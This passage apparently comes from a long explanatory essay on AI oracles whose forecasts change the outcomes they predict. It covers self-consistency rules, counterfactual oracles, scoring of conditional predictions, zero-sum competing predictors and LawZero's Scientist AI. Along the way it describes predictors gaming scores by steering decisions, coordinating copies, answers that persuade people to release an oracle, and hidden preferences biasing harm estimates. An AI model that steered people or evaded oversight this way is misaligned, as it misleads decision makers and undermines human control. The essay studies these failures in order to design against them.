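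Requiring only that the resulting chance lie somewhere in the announced set is too weak. The full range from 0 to 1 always meets this requirement but is useless. The set containing only 0.1 and the set containing only 0.9 also meet it, and because they don't overlap, there is no smallest acceptable set that the oracle could report by default.

Heitzig therefore asks for *strong self-consistency*. A reader who hears a set may narrow it down and act on part of it, for instance by taking only the hopeful end seriously. A set C is strongly self-consistent if it contains exactly the chances that could result from all such readings:

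C = { f(C′) : C′ is a part of C },

where f(C′) is the chance of success if people act as though the oracle had announced C′. No reading of the answer can then make it false, and the answer includes no number that no reading would produce. The parts of C include C itself and the empty set, which stands for no answer at all. The set containing only 0.1 therefore fails, because the empty set leads to 0.4.

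### Finding the smallest set

We find the answer by starting with the empty set and adding each result to it. The empty set leads to 0.40. If a reader acts on 0.40, the chance becomes 0.31, so we add 0.31 too. The set now contains 0.31 and 0.40, and the table shows what follows from each of its subsets.

| What the reader acts on | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| No answer | 0.40 |
| 0.40 | 0.31 |
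| 0.31 and 0.40 | 0.27 |
| 0.31 | 0.23 |

These four numbers form the next set, which has 16 parts, and the process continues. The numbers fall towards 0.10 and settle there. Some sequences approach a limit without reaching it, so Heitzig adds the limits to the set.

The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest strongly self-consistent set exists. The proof requires only that enlarging a set C never shrinks F(C), the set of all chances that could follow from C and its parts. This holds because a larger set has all the old parts and some new ones.

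A set C is sealed if F(C) lies inside C, so that no reading of the set leads out of it. The full range from 0 to 1 is sealed. L is the overlap of all the sealed sets. Every reading of L is also a reading of each sealed set, so it leads to a chance inside all of them, which means L is sealed too. Since F(L) lies inside L, applying F to F(L) gives only chances already in F(L), so F(L) is also sealed. L lies inside every sealed set, including F(L), so L and F(L) are the same set and L is strongly self-consistent. Every other strongly self-consistent set contains L, because all such sets are sealed.

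Unlike Simon's argument, the proof doesn't require the reaction to be continuous. It also identifies one answer instead of only showing that one exists. That answer always contains the baseline, so it is never empty. If the forecast has no influence, the answer shrinks to the ordinary probability. Unlike the answer under the exponential scoring rule, it doesn't depend on whether the founder asks for the chance of success or of failure.

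For the start-up, the smallest set contains everything from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered points up to 0.40, but not 0.8 or 0.9. Starting from a baseline of 0.4, the process falls to 0.1 and never reaches a confident forecast, even though one would also have come true.

Heitzig therefore offers an even-handed alternative, the smallest strongly self-consistent set that includes the baseline and every number that would come true if predicted on its own. For the start-up, this set is the range from 0.10 to 0.90.

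### From the baseline to an equilibrium

A set with scattered points is awkward to report, so Heitzig also considers oracles that may announce only intervals. He proves that the smallest strongly self-consistent interval is then very simple, provided two conditions hold:

- The resulting chance changes continuously with a single announced number and never falls when that number rises.
- Announcing a range never leads to a chance outside those that the individual numbers in the range would produce.

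Under these conditions, the interval runs from the baseline to the equilibrium that a forecaster would reach by announcing the baseline and then repeatedly announcing the latest result. For the start-up, the sequence is 0.40, 0.31, 0.23, 0.17 and so on down to 0.10, so the answer is "between 0.10 and 0.40". Heitzig's founder doesn't quite meet the second condition, but the interval is the same.

The equilibrium in the answer need not be the one nearest the baseline. If the baseline were 0.6, the interval would run from 0.10 to 0.60, although 0.9 is closer to the baseline than 0.1. Heitzig rejects choosing the nearest equilibrium because announcing an interval up to 0.9 could still lead the founder to the equilibrium at 0.1.

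When a forecast has little influence, the interval is narrow. For the company whose chance of default is 0.21 + 0.3 × forecast, the baseline is 28.5 percent if lenders who see no forecast act as they would on a forecast of 25 percent. The only equilibrium is 30 percent, so the oracle would report a range 1.5 percentage points wide.

The second condition may fail where it matters most. Depositors could find "between 10 and 60 percent" more alarming than "60 percent", because they might take the range as a sign that nobody understands the bank. The chance of a run could then rise above 60 percent, outside the announced range. Strong self-consistency doesn't depend on this condition, so an acceptable interval would still exist, but it could be much wider and harder to calculate.

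### Choosing by written criteria

Bengio and colleagues accept that a choice has to be made. In their design, the predictor estimates what would follow from each announcement, and separate software, the *scaffold*, decides what to release. If several forecasts would come true once announced, the scaffold must choose between them by explicit criteria that people can audit. If none would, it can release one that would be nearly accurate.

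Their acceptable criteria include the predictor's calibration on existing data, how closely a forecast would match the outcome it leads to, and the predicted chance of a harmful event that people have specified. In the bank example, only the last criterion distinguishes the three forecasts, because they come from the same predictor, with the same past record, and all match their outcomes exactly. If the specified harm is a bank failure, the scaffold prints 10 percent.

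Heitzig presents his rule as a candidate for this step that requires no judgement about harm, but it can select a much more harmful forecast than a rule that considers harm would. Suppose that rumours alone have raised the chance of a bank run to 65 percent, and that depositors react to ranges as the theorem requires. Heitzig's rule gives "between 65 and 90 percent", and after people read it, the chance of a run is at least 66 percent. A forecast of 10 percent would have been just as honest and would have made a run unlikely.

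Harm is easy to judge for a sound bank but harder for the start-up. A forecast of 0.9 would help the founder but might draw money away from a rival with a better product. Bengio and colleagues insist that people, not the AI, must decide what counts as harm, but they don't claim to know how to do this well. They say a definition that could withstand optimisation pressure would arguably already solve the alignment problem. Their design needs only an imperfect definition, because the definition affects what the system releases and not how the predictor learns.

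The harm estimates also come from the predictor. If training left it with a hidden preference, it could bias those estimates, and an auditor who read only the written criteria would not notice.

### The choice moves to whoever writes the rule

Heitzig's rule determines the oracle's answer once the oracle has estimated how people would react to every possible answer. But somebody has to pick the rule, and his two versions give the start-up different chances of success. By his formula, the chance is about 22 percent if the oracle announces the smallest set and about 41 percent if it announces the even-handed range. Heitzig leaves open which version is better.

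The baseline involves a judgement too. Heitzig defines it as what happens when the oracle gives no answer, but people can read meaning into the lack of an answer. If a newspaper has printed a figure every morning for years and one day prints none, depositors may assume the news is bad.

The oracle may also regain some discretion through its estimates. Under the interval rule, a baseline of 59 percent for the bank gives a report of "10 to 59 percent", and a baseline of 61 percent gives "61 to 90 percent". An oracle that could shift its baseline estimate by two points could choose between these reports. This would be hard to detect, because only the answer the oracle announces has an observable result, so with a single bank nobody can check what it assumed about the other answers. Heitzig lists this as an open problem.

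Even so, a written rule is better than leaving the choice to the oracle. Whoever writes the rule has to commit to it before knowing which bank or start-up it will affect, and others can read it and object, so it is hard to write it to favour a particular outcome. The harm criterion seems better where nearly everyone agrees which outcome is bad, such as the failure of a sound bank. Heitzig's rule is more attractive where people disagree about what is better, or where nobody wants an AI's designers to decide.

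### Deciding with a wide interval

Whether a range is useful depends on the decision. Heitzig suggests using ranges for safety checks, where a system compares an estimated risk with a limit. For example, a company might let an AI agent install a software patch only if the risk of serious damage is below 1 percent. The agent can install the patch if the range is 0.2 to 0.8 percent, but not if it is 2 to 3 percent. If the range is 0.5 to 3 percent, the system can refer the decision to a person. The range is more useful here than a single number because it shows when the answer depends on how people respond to it.

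The range is less useful to an investor in the start-up. If she breaks even at a 30 percent chance of success, neither "0.10 to 0.40" nor "0.10 to 0.90" settles whether she should invest. Heitzig took the choice of a number away from the oracle, so she has to pick one from the range herself, as do the founder and all the other investors. Strong self-consistency ensures that the result stays within the range if they all act on the same part of it, but it doesn't help them agree on which part.

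The choice may belong to the people who act on the prediction, but a range alone doesn't give them the information they need to make it. An oracle with almost no information about the company could also answer "between 0.10 and 0.90." That answer leaves out two of this oracle's findings, that the chance is 0.4 if it stays silent and that people's expectations could sustain either 0.1 or 0.9. Investors who knew this could try to agree to fund the company together. The oracle could report these findings separately, but people would react to that report too, so its designers would have to work out that reaction before they could call the fuller answer correct.

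## Can the question be put so that the answer does not affect its own score?

An oracle gains nothing by steering if its answer cannot change the outcome it is scored on. There are two main ways to arrange this. One is to score only answers that nobody has read. The other is to ask what would follow from each action a person might take, so that the forecast does not depend on how that person reacts to it.

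### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke call their design a *counterfactual oracle* because it predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer.

1. Someone asks about a quantity that a machine can measure later, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle writes its answer, and a random device decides whether to hide it. The chance of hiding it is small.
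3. If the device hides the answer, nobody ever sees it. An automated system waits for the result, scores the answer with a proper scoring rule and gives the oracle that score as its reward.
4. If the device does not hide the answer, the oracle gets a reward of zero and the operators shut it down. Only then do they read the answer.

The oracle's expected reward is therefore

chance of hiding × expected score when nobody reads the answer.

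If nobody reads the oracle's answer, the answer cannot affect the result, just as a forecast cannot affect whether it rains. The oracle therefore scores best by answering honestly.

In the earlier example, the company's chance of default is 0.21 + 0.3 × forecast if lenders see the forecast, and 28.5 percent if they don't. An oracle scored on published answers does best by announcing 15 percent. A counterfactual oracle is scored only when its answer is hidden, so it does best by answering 28.5 percent. Answering 15 percent instead would add 0.018 to its expected penalty when the answer is hidden and gain it nothing when lenders read the answer.

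Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and at least one of its possible answers would persuade people to release it, after which it could collect the highest possible reward. Under the counterfactual design, the oracle gains nothing by writing that answer. The answer persuades nobody if the device hides it, and if people do read it, the oracle's reward is already final. This argument requires that the oracle aims only to maximize its reward for the current question and that it cannot manipulate the automated scorer. An oracle that had picked up some other aim in training could still try to influence people through its answers, since they would read most of them.

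Armstrong and O'Rourke also trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Without a published forecast, the companies earned 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. With a published forecast, a company earned 70 percent of that amount plus 60 percent of the forecast. The network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published forecasts did not. For a company that would earn 6 without a forecast, the trained network predicts 6, and publishing this raises the profit to 7.8. The training does not steer the network toward 10.5, the only forecast that would still be correct after publication.

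### What hiding the answers costs

The oracle learns only from hidden answers. If the device hides one answer in a hundred, the operators must ask a hundred questions to get one result for training. Hiding more answers speeds up training but leaves people with fewer answers to use. Armstrong and O'Rourke reduce this problem by letting people ask many questions at once, with one random draw for the whole batch.

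*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant that hides answers only in the imagined world the oracle uses for planning, so users still receive every answer. However, the oracle has to rely on its own model to predict what would happen if its answer were hidden, and there are no real cases of hidden answers to use in correcting that model.

The automated system must also be able to check each answer, which rules out many important questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle has a reason to answer well only if doctors test the treatment when its answer is hidden. Questions about the distant future are difficult too, because the score would arrive decades later.

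When the device hides an answer, nobody may ask a second oracle the same question. Otherwise the first oracle could predict a world influenced by people reading the second one's answer. This condition would be hard to meet if many companies sold AI forecasts, since people could still read the others when one was hidden.

A more basic objection, from Heitzig, is that someone who reads the answer to a counterfactual question is not in the situation it describes, and knew this when asking. If the outcome depends on what that person believes, the answer does not predict what will happen in their actual situation.

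In the traffic example, a counterfactual oracle gives a 90 percent chance of a jam on the bridge, which is the chance if drivers see no warning. Once drivers read this, the chance falls to 10 percent, so the answer is 80 percentage points too high as a forecast of that morning's traffic.

But the same answer could be what the city's engineers need to decide whether to widen the bridge. A counterfactual answer is useful to people who want to prevent a danger, because they are asking what would happen if they did nothing. It is also useful when readers react only weakly. For the company, publishing 28.5 percent leads to a default risk of 29.6 percent, an error of about one point. Heitzig's own method also needs a counterfactual answer, because his interval starts from the baseline, the chance of the event when the oracle gives no answer.

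Sometimes people need only the best option from a list, such as which of ten shares will rise most. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question *top answer preserving* if the best answer is the same whether or not anyone hears it. An oracle that answers such a question openly gives the same answer as a counterfactual oracle would. The worst questions for an open oracle are those where naming an unlikely option makes it likely, as can happen with shares.

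### Asking what each action would lead to

A person making a decision usually wants to know what will happen if she takes a particular action, so she can ask for *conditional predictions*, one for each action she is considering, and then choose. Her choice can't make any of these predictions false, because each one already assumes a particular choice. Central banks do something similar when they publish forecasts for different paths of interest rates. A counterfactual question is the special case where the action is to ignore the oracle.

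The decision maker takes only one action, so she can check only one of the predictions. In 2010 Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed how a predictor can exploit this. Hudson retells their example, in which action 1 succeeds half the time and action 2 succeeds a quarter of the time. The decision maker is a manager who always takes the action with the higher predicted chance of success. She grades the prediction for that action with the logarithmic score, using natural logarithms, so scores closer to zero are better.

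| Predicted success of action 1 | Predicted success of action 2 | Action taken | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (true) | 25% (true) | 1 | −0.69 |
| 20% (false) | 25% (true) | 2 | −0.56 |

The predictor scores better by understating action 1's chance of success, because the result of action 2 is easier to predict. The manager's chance of success falls by half, and she never finds out that the prediction was false because she never tries action 1.

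Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule can prevent this if the manager always takes the action that looks best. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so it gives the same score for correctly predicting a 75 percent chance of failure as for correctly predicting a 75 percent chance of success. When there are only two outcomes, the curve G, which gives the score for a correct prediction, bends upwards and has the same height at 25 and 75 percent. It must therefore be lower at 50 percent than at 25, so under every such rule an action with a 25 percent chance of success leads to a higher score than one with a 50 percent chance.

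In Hudson's intensive care example, a predictor would score best by reporting a 90 percent risk of death without extra care and an even higher risk with it. The hospital would then withhold the extra care.

Paying experts for improving on an earlier forecast causes a related problem. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a manager choosing between two software developers. The current forecasts give developer A a 60 percent chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80 percent chance. An expert agrees about B but believes A's chance is 70 percent. If the expert is honest, the manager hires B and the expert earns nothing, because the forecast for B hasn't improved. The expert does better by claiming that B's chance is below 70 percent, so that the manager hires A and the expert can be paid for improving A's forecast.

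The three main proposals for fixing conditional predictions are that the manager sometimes chooses at random, rewards the predictor according to how well things turn out, or makes several predictors compete.

### Choosing at random

Chen and colleagues have the manager give every action some chance, and divide the score by the chance of the action she takes:

score = ordinary score / chance of taking that action.

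If the manager has a 10 percent chance of taking an action, the prediction for it is scored only one time in ten, but that score is multiplied by ten. On average, the predictor therefore gets the sum of its ordinary scores for all the actions, whatever the manager's chances of taking each one. In the example, honest predictions have an expected total of −0.69 − 0.56, or about −1.26. Reporting 20 percent for action 1 lowers this to −1.48, and the predictor cannot make up the loss by influencing the manager's choice.

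Chen and colleagues proved that a scoring rule can make predictors strictly prefer honesty about every action only if the manager gives every action some chance of being chosen. If she would never take action 2, predictors who disagreed only about action 2 would expect the same score from any given report, so no scoring rule could make each of them strictly prefer to report what it believed.

This gets expensive as the risk shrinks. If the manager takes a poor action one time in a thousand, the score for that action is multiplied by a thousand. Chen and colleagues also work out how small the risk can be on a fixed budget. If the manager has 1,000 dollars to spend and could owe up to 10 dollars for an action before scaling, she must give that action a chance of at least 1 percent.

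They admit that the promise to choose at random isn't credible, because a manager who has just learned which developer is faster will want to hire that one. The problem is much worse when one of the actions could be catastrophic. An oracle could describe a good action as catastrophic and never be tested, because nobody would accept even a tiny probability of taking that action.

### Paying for good results

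Another approach is to give the predictor a share in the manager's success. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules* (2020), worked out which payments of this kind lead an expert to recommend the best action. One of them, in its simplest form, is

score = r × y − r²/2,

where r is the predicted chance of success for the recommended action, and y is 1 if the project succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the true chance is q, the best report is r = q, with an expected score of q²/2. That is 0.125 for action 1 and 0.031 for action 2, so the predictor recommends action 1 and reports 50 percent.

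Oesterheld and Conitzer explain such rules as a sale of shares in the project. Each share pays 1 dollar if the project succeeds, and the price rises as the expert buys more. The expert keeps buying until the price of another share equals the chance of success, so the size of the purchase reveals that chance. Owning shares also gives the expert a reason to recommend the best action.

They proved that this method can strictly reward the expert's honesty only about which action is best and how much utility (value to the manager) to expect from it. Any extra reward for predicting the details would favour actions with predictable results. For example, suppose the best action leads to ten equally likely outcomes and a bad action always leads to the same outcome. Under a common version of the squared penalty, a correct prediction scores 0.1 for the best action and 1 for the bad one.

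Chen, Kash and Ruberry later also considered asking a single expert to recommend an action. They found that, for many kinds of preferences, this can reveal the best action without the decision maker having to choose at random.

This approach is a problem for an oracle because somebody has to say how good each outcome is. The manager doesn't need a complete list in advance, because she can rate the outcome after it happens. But in *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, a longer account of the competition proposal, Hudson warns that an AI rewarded according to such ratings could gain by influencing the person who gives them, for instance with bribes or threats. The approach also gives up goal-freedom entirely, because the predictor recommends the best action only when its reward depends on what happens in the world.

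### Making predictors compete

Hudson's solution uses at least two predictors and scores each against the other:

score of A = ordinary score of A − ordinary score of B.

Both ordinary scores are for the action the manager takes. With more than two predictors, each one's final score is its ordinary score minus the average of the others' ordinary scores. The final scores always add up to zero, so the competition is *zero-sum*. If the predictors disagree about an action, the manager believes the more favourable prediction and then takes the action that looks best.

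The table applies this to Othman and Sandholm's example. Any prediction it doesn't mention is honest.

| Predictions | Action taken | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A gives action 1 a 20% chance | 1 | −0.22 | +0.22 |
| Both give action 1 a 20% chance | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A gives action 2 a 60% chance | 2 | −0.25 | +0.25 |

Getting the manager to take a more predictable action no longer helps A, because it improves B's ordinary score by the same amount. If both predictors make the false predictions in the third row, either one can gain 0.22 by switching to the true 50 percent, which leads the manager to take action 1.

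Hudson's proof generalises this reasoning. It shows that every predictor's expected score is zero at equilibrium, where no predictor can do better by changing its own report. If the manager takes an action because one predictor overstated the action's benefits, another can outscore that predictor by reporting honestly on the action without changing her decision. If all the predictors understate the benefits of the best action, any of them can outscore the rest by reporting them honestly, which leads the manager to take that action. Neither situation can be an equilibrium, so at equilibrium the manager takes the best action and gets honest predictions for it.

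This proof relies on the manager believing the more favourable prediction. If she believed the less favourable one, a single predictor could deter her from the best action with a falsely pessimistic prediction, which would then never be tested. With two predictors, averaging their predictions also works if the manager has fairly ordinary preferences, such as maximising expected utility. With three or more, one predictor may be unable to raise the average enough to correct the others. Hudson shows that averaging works again if predictors can form groups that change their reports together.

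The predictors have less reason to be accurate about actions the manager doesn't take, though competition still limits their errors. Both could give action 2 a 10 percent chance instead of the correct 25 percent without either losing anything. But if both gave it 5 percent, either one could gain by raising its prediction to just over 50 percent. The manager would then take action 2, and that predictor would score better than its rival. To get honest predictions for more actions, the manager can choose at random among the ones she finds acceptable. Unlike the method of Chen and colleagues, this never requires her to risk a catastrophic action.

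Hudson also proved that zero-sum rules are the only symmetric scoring rules that achieve this result, so developers can't expect ordinary accuracy training to make conditional predictions honest.

*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), a paper on scoring advice, treats random choice, payment by results, joint scoring and several other repairs as interchangeable ways to score advice against an outcome it did not distort. These repairs place very different demands on the manager, though they may be interchangeable in a proof. The manager has to take bad actions under random choice, put a value on outcomes under payment by results, and find two equally well-informed predictors under Hudson's joint scoring.

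### Hudson's experiment

Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A neural network with random weights set the true probabilities. The simulated decision maker had random preferences and was more likely to take actions whose predicted outcomes it preferred. Hudson included each prediction's effect on the decision in the training process, so that the models would have an incentive to steer.

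A model trained alone became the most accurate about the actions that the decision maker took. Its average accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the decision maker's utility levelled off. When models competed, both kinds of accuracy improved and utility kept rising. For the model trained alone, the worse its prediction for an action, the more it gained by keeping the decision maker away from that action, so the prediction never improved.

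Hudson then tried to train steering out of models that had already learned it. Competition between two slightly different versions of a model reduced steering faster and by more than removing the reward for steering did. Competition between identical copies did about as well as removing the reward.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. The models were tiny and the world was artificial. The competing predictors were also versions of the same model, which made the theory's most demanding assumption easier to satisfy.

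### When the predictors know different things

Hudson's proof assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities. *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules* explains how it can fail when they don't. Suppose predictor B knows nothing and always says 50 percent, and the manager averages the two predictions for each action and takes the action with the higher average. If A honestly predicts 50 percent for action 1 and 25 percent for action 2, the averages are 50 and 37.5 percent. The manager takes action 1, and A scores zero. If A instead says 20 percent for action 1, that average falls to 35 percent, the manager takes action 2, and A gains 0.13. B's ordinary score is the same whatever happens, so it no longer cancels A's reward for getting the manager to take the more predictable action.

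One way to get predictors with the same knowledge is to use two copies of one model. Each copy has to treat the other's prediction as fixed, even though it could work out that the other will make the same prediction. Hudson says nobody yet knows how to ensure that a model reasons this way and keeps doing so.

Two copies that coordinated could give the false predictions in the third row of the table and both score zero, the same score they would get by being honest. A pair that cared only about its score would have no reason to do this. But if both had developed a preference for action 2, they could act on it without lowering their scores. Zero-sum scoring removes the motive that comes from the score, but it does not stop two predictors that share another motive from coordinating.

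Hudson spent much of the project looking for a rule that would work when predictors have private information, and now doubts that one exists. Each predictor does best by reporting what it would believe about an action if it learned that the manager had taken it. Learning this would tell it something about what the others had reported, so its best report can differ from its current belief. Hudson conjectures that predictors who repeatedly see each other's predictions could come to agree on the best estimate. But a predictor might mislead the others early on and benefit from their mistakes later.

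### Vague actions and missing details

An oracle can still steer people with honest conditional predictions if the action is vague. In Hudson's example, a diner asks how much she would enjoy each nearby restaurant. The prediction depends on what she would order, and a pessimistic one might lead her to order something cheap. She can solve this by asking about particular dishes. Even with 1,024 dishes, she can find the best one in ten comparisons by repeatedly splitting the options in half and asking which half would lead to a better meal.

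The list of outcomes matters too. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) gives the example of a manager who can keep an old software system or install a new one. She values the four possible results at 10 (exceeds the target), 9 (meets it), 5 (minor failure) and 0 (major failure). Their chances are 5, 65, 25 and 5 percent with the old system, and 45, 30, 5 and 20 percent with the new one. If a prediction groups two results together, she assumes the two are equally likely.

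| Results in the prediction | Value of old system | Value of new system |
|---|---|---|
| All four listed separately | 7.60 | 7.45 |
| The two good results grouped | 7.90 | 7.38 |
| The two good results grouped, and the two failures grouped | 7.40 | 7.75 |

The probabilities are correct in all three cases, but the manager chooses the new system if the prediction doesn't separate minor failures from major ones. An oracle that decides how to group the results can therefore steer her without saying anything false.

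Hudson and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can reliably lead a single AI to choose the right groups. Such a rule would have to give the simplest grouping the top score whenever it is good enough, and the AI could then use that grouping even when it is not good enough. Their remedy is again competition, in which one AI proposes a grouping and another may split the groups further. If the split changes the manager's decision, the second AI gains score and the first loses it. The first AI therefore does best by proposing the simplest grouping for which further splitting would not change the decision.

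### Conditioning a language model

People can also condition a prediction on facts about the world instead of on their own actions. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) propose doing this with large language models, which they regard as having learned from text to predict the world. The user describes a situation, and the model predicts what someone would write in it. For example, a user could describe a careful team of researchers who have spent years on a problem, and ask for the team's report.

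Hubinger and colleagues argued that this was the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman abilities out of language models. Their main reason was that accurate prediction is a simple objective, which gives developers a better chance of training a model that really has it. But they warned of potentially fatal problems. If a user asks for a brilliant report from the future, the model might predict that the most likely author is a malign AI. It would then predict what that AI would write, and the user would receive a dangerous text from a model with no bad intentions. They proposed choosing conditions that make a human author more likely.

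Conditioning on a fact can also give the wrong answer to a question about an action. Suppose doctors have mostly given extra care to the sickest patients. Receiving extra care is then evidence that a patient is very ill, so a model that conditions on it will predict a higher risk of death. A doctor deciding whether to provide the care needs to know how it would change this patient's risk. If the hospital misreads the prediction and withholds the care, it will never collect the results that would correct the mistake.

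### When other people read the forecasts

Naming an action in the question removes the oracle's influence only if that action covers every way people might react to the answer. This is plausible when a manager consults an oracle in private, but a public forecast has other readers, who may react in ways the named action doesn't cover.

Suppose a central bank asks for the chance of a run on a bank with and without an emergency loan, and the oracle publishes both answers. With the loan, the chance is 5 percent whatever depositors read. Without it, depositors respond to the published figure as in the newspaper example, so 10, 60 and 90 percent would each prove correct. The central bank makes the loan only if the published chance without it is above 50 percent. If the oracle publishes 10 percent, the central bank makes no loan and the chance of a run is 10 percent. If it publishes 90 percent,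 the central bank makes the loan. The oracle can honestly give either answer, and its choice determines whether the bank gets the loan.

Competition between predictors doesn't determine which answer the oracle gives. In *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson also applies zero-sum scoring to forecasts that name no action. One predictor's forecast is public, and the others stay hidden until the result is known. In equilibrium, all the predictors announce the same fixed point, if one exists, and they score no better at one fixed point than at another. In the example of the company with lenders, this scoring replaces the misleading 15 percent with the correct 30 percent. In the bank run example, it removes any reward for extreme forecasts, but the predictors could still all announce 90 percent. Hudson calls this a second-best solution that could turn out disastrously.

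The central bank could keep the forecasts private until it has decided. It could also treat the announcement as part of the action, much as in the design by Bengio and colleagues, and ask the oracle for the chance of a run under each combination of published figure and loan. Officials, rather than the oracle, would then choose the combination. But depositors must see only the published figure, since learning how officials chose it could change their reaction.

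## Can training leave a predictor with no stake in the outcome?

The designs in the previous section arrange an oracle's score so that steering cannot raise it. Bengio and colleagues want to keep all effects of an oracle's answers out of its training. Their Scientist AI is the fullest current attempt at a goal-free oracle. LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025, is building it.

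The design has three parts. Software rewrites the training text to record who said what. A neural network, the Predictor, learns to assign probabilities to statements about the world. The scaffold, ordinary code outside the network, selects which answers to release.

### Recording who said what

People usually write because they want something, and a language model learns by imitating what they write. Bengio and colleagues think such a model may pick up human drives, including self-preservation. They therefore want to turn most text into records of *communication acts*. If a bank's director says the bank is sound, the data will contain "the director said on 3 March that the bank is sound". Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements enter the data as plain facts.

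Whether the bank is sound becomes a hidden variable, and the Predictor estimates its probability because the bank's soundness helps explain what people said. Another model, the Explainer, proposes hidden statements that might be relevant, and it must always include the truth of any claim that someone has made. Suppose 80 percent of banks are sound, and directors call their banks sound 99 percent of the time when they are and 90 percent of the time when they aren't. The director's remark then raises the probability that the bank is sound only from 80 to about 81 percent.

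*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a non-technical overview from LawZero, gives the example of an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model would learn to repeat the claim. A model trained on the rewritten text would mainly learn more about the people who make it.

This depends on the Predictor learning what it means for a statement to be true rather than just widely repeated, even in subjects where the data contain few measured facts. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect this but list it as an assumption that developers should test.

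### What consequence-invariant training forbids

The Predictor's target is a *Bayesian posterior*. This starts with a prior, which gives every possible causal model of the world some probability and favours simpler ones. It then gives more weight to the models that best explain the data. In symbols,

Pₙ(·) = P₀(· | Dₙ),

where P₀ is the prior, Dₙ is a fixed set of n records and Pₙ is the posterior. The training loss is zero only if all the Predictor's answers match the posterior. Bengio and colleagues call such a predictor honest, though it can still be wrong if the data are poor.

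In the earlier example of a company and its lenders, a forecast of 15 percent scored better than the correct 30 percent because it made default less likely. The Scientist AI's loss doesn't give the lower forecast this advantage. It measures only how far a forecast is from the posterior, and nothing that happens after the forecast is released can change the posterior for that training run.

*Consequence-invariant training* means that no signal in training depends on the effects of deploying the predictor's answers. It forbids developers to

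- reward or penalise the Predictor for what happens after people read its answers, including whether they approve of them
- add the results of its answers to the data during the same training run
- choose between saved versions of the Predictor by how accurate or useful they were after deployment
- favour a version because someone predicts that its deployment would have good effects, even if the effect is greater safety.

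The Predictor may still learn to forecast the consequences of its answers, and the scaffold may use those forecasts when it applies its written criteria.

Bengio and colleagues also define the idea mathematically, in terms of relabelling the possible futures without changing the past or any prior probability. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a predictor and its relabelled counterpart in exactly the same way.

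They illustrate this with a number that rises or falls by 1 at each step. Any published chance of a rise between 25 and 75 percent becomes the true chance. A predictor could steer the number towards 10 by announcing 75 percent whenever the number is below 10 and 25 percent whenever it is above, so it would announce 75 percent at both 5 and −5. But swapping up and down turns 5 into −5 and a 75 percent chance of a rise into a 25 percent chance. A predictor that treats mirror-image futures alike, as the exact posterior does, must therefore announce 25 percent at −5 if it announces 75 percent at 5, so it cannot steer towards 10 from both 5 and −5.

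Such a predictor could still steer towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the protection is limited by the number of such symmetries. A bank run and a quiet day at the bank are unlikely to be mirror images, since they usually have different causes and different prior probabilities. It is also hard to check from outside whether a predictor meets the definition, so in practice people would have to inspect the training code.

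### Treating an announcement as an intervention

The Predictor treats its own published answer as an *intervention*, something set from outside. A published 90 percent chance of a bank run can therefore change what happens next, but the Predictor doesn't use it as evidence about the bank's accounts. If it did, the figure would suggest that the accounts were bad, because bad accounts would have led to that answer. Depositors may still read the figure as a sign of bad accounts, and the Predictor has to forecast that reaction.

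In the newspaper example, someone could ask the Predictor for the chance of a run if the newspaper prints 30 percent, and the answer would be 25 percent. If the newspaper prints 60 percent, the answer would be 60 percent. Each question has a single answer, so the training target doesn't need a fixed point.

If someone asks for the chance of a run, the posterior averages over the figures that the newspaper might print. Suppose it assigns a probability of one half to each of two figures, 10 percent and 90 percent. It then gives a 50 percent chance of a run. That answer is definite, but if the newspaper printed it, the chance would become about 48 percent.

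Self-consistency therefore matters only when the scaffold chooses a figure q to release. It looks for one that satisfies

q = Q(run | do(published figure = q)),

where Q is the Predictor's answer. The figures 10, 60 and 90 percent all qualify, and the scaffold chooses between them by its written criteria.

Before releasing a figure, the scaffold also applies a *guardrail*, which compares the predicted risk of harm if it releases the figure with the risk if it releases nothing. The guardrail measures the difference in *log-odds*, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that something happens to the chance that it doesn't. Suppose the chance of a run is 25 percent if the newspaper prints no figure, and the guardrail blocks any figure that raises the log-odds of a run by 0.5 or more.

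| Figure | Chance of a run | Rise in log-odds | Guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | none | release |
| 60% | 60% | 1.5 | withhold |
| 90% | 90% | 3.3 | withhold |

The guardrail works only if printing nothing is the cautious choice, as Bengio and colleagues assume. If a missing forecast would frighten depositors and raise the chance of a bank run to 80 percent, the guardrail would let the newspaper print a forecast of 60 percent.

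The arrangement depends on good answers about what would follow each possible announcement. Fornasiere and colleagues say that ensuring such answers remains an open problem.

### The safety bound

Training only approaches the posterior. Along the way it could produce an imperfect Predictor whose errors happen to serve some harmful outcome. To study this risk, Bengio and colleagues have people specify a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. They call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of that event by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering. They prove that, at every step of training,

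probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Both factors use *loss bands*, which are groups of Predictors with about the same loss. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the networks have random weights. C_bad is an upper bound on the factor by which training can increase the share of dangerous Predictors within a band.

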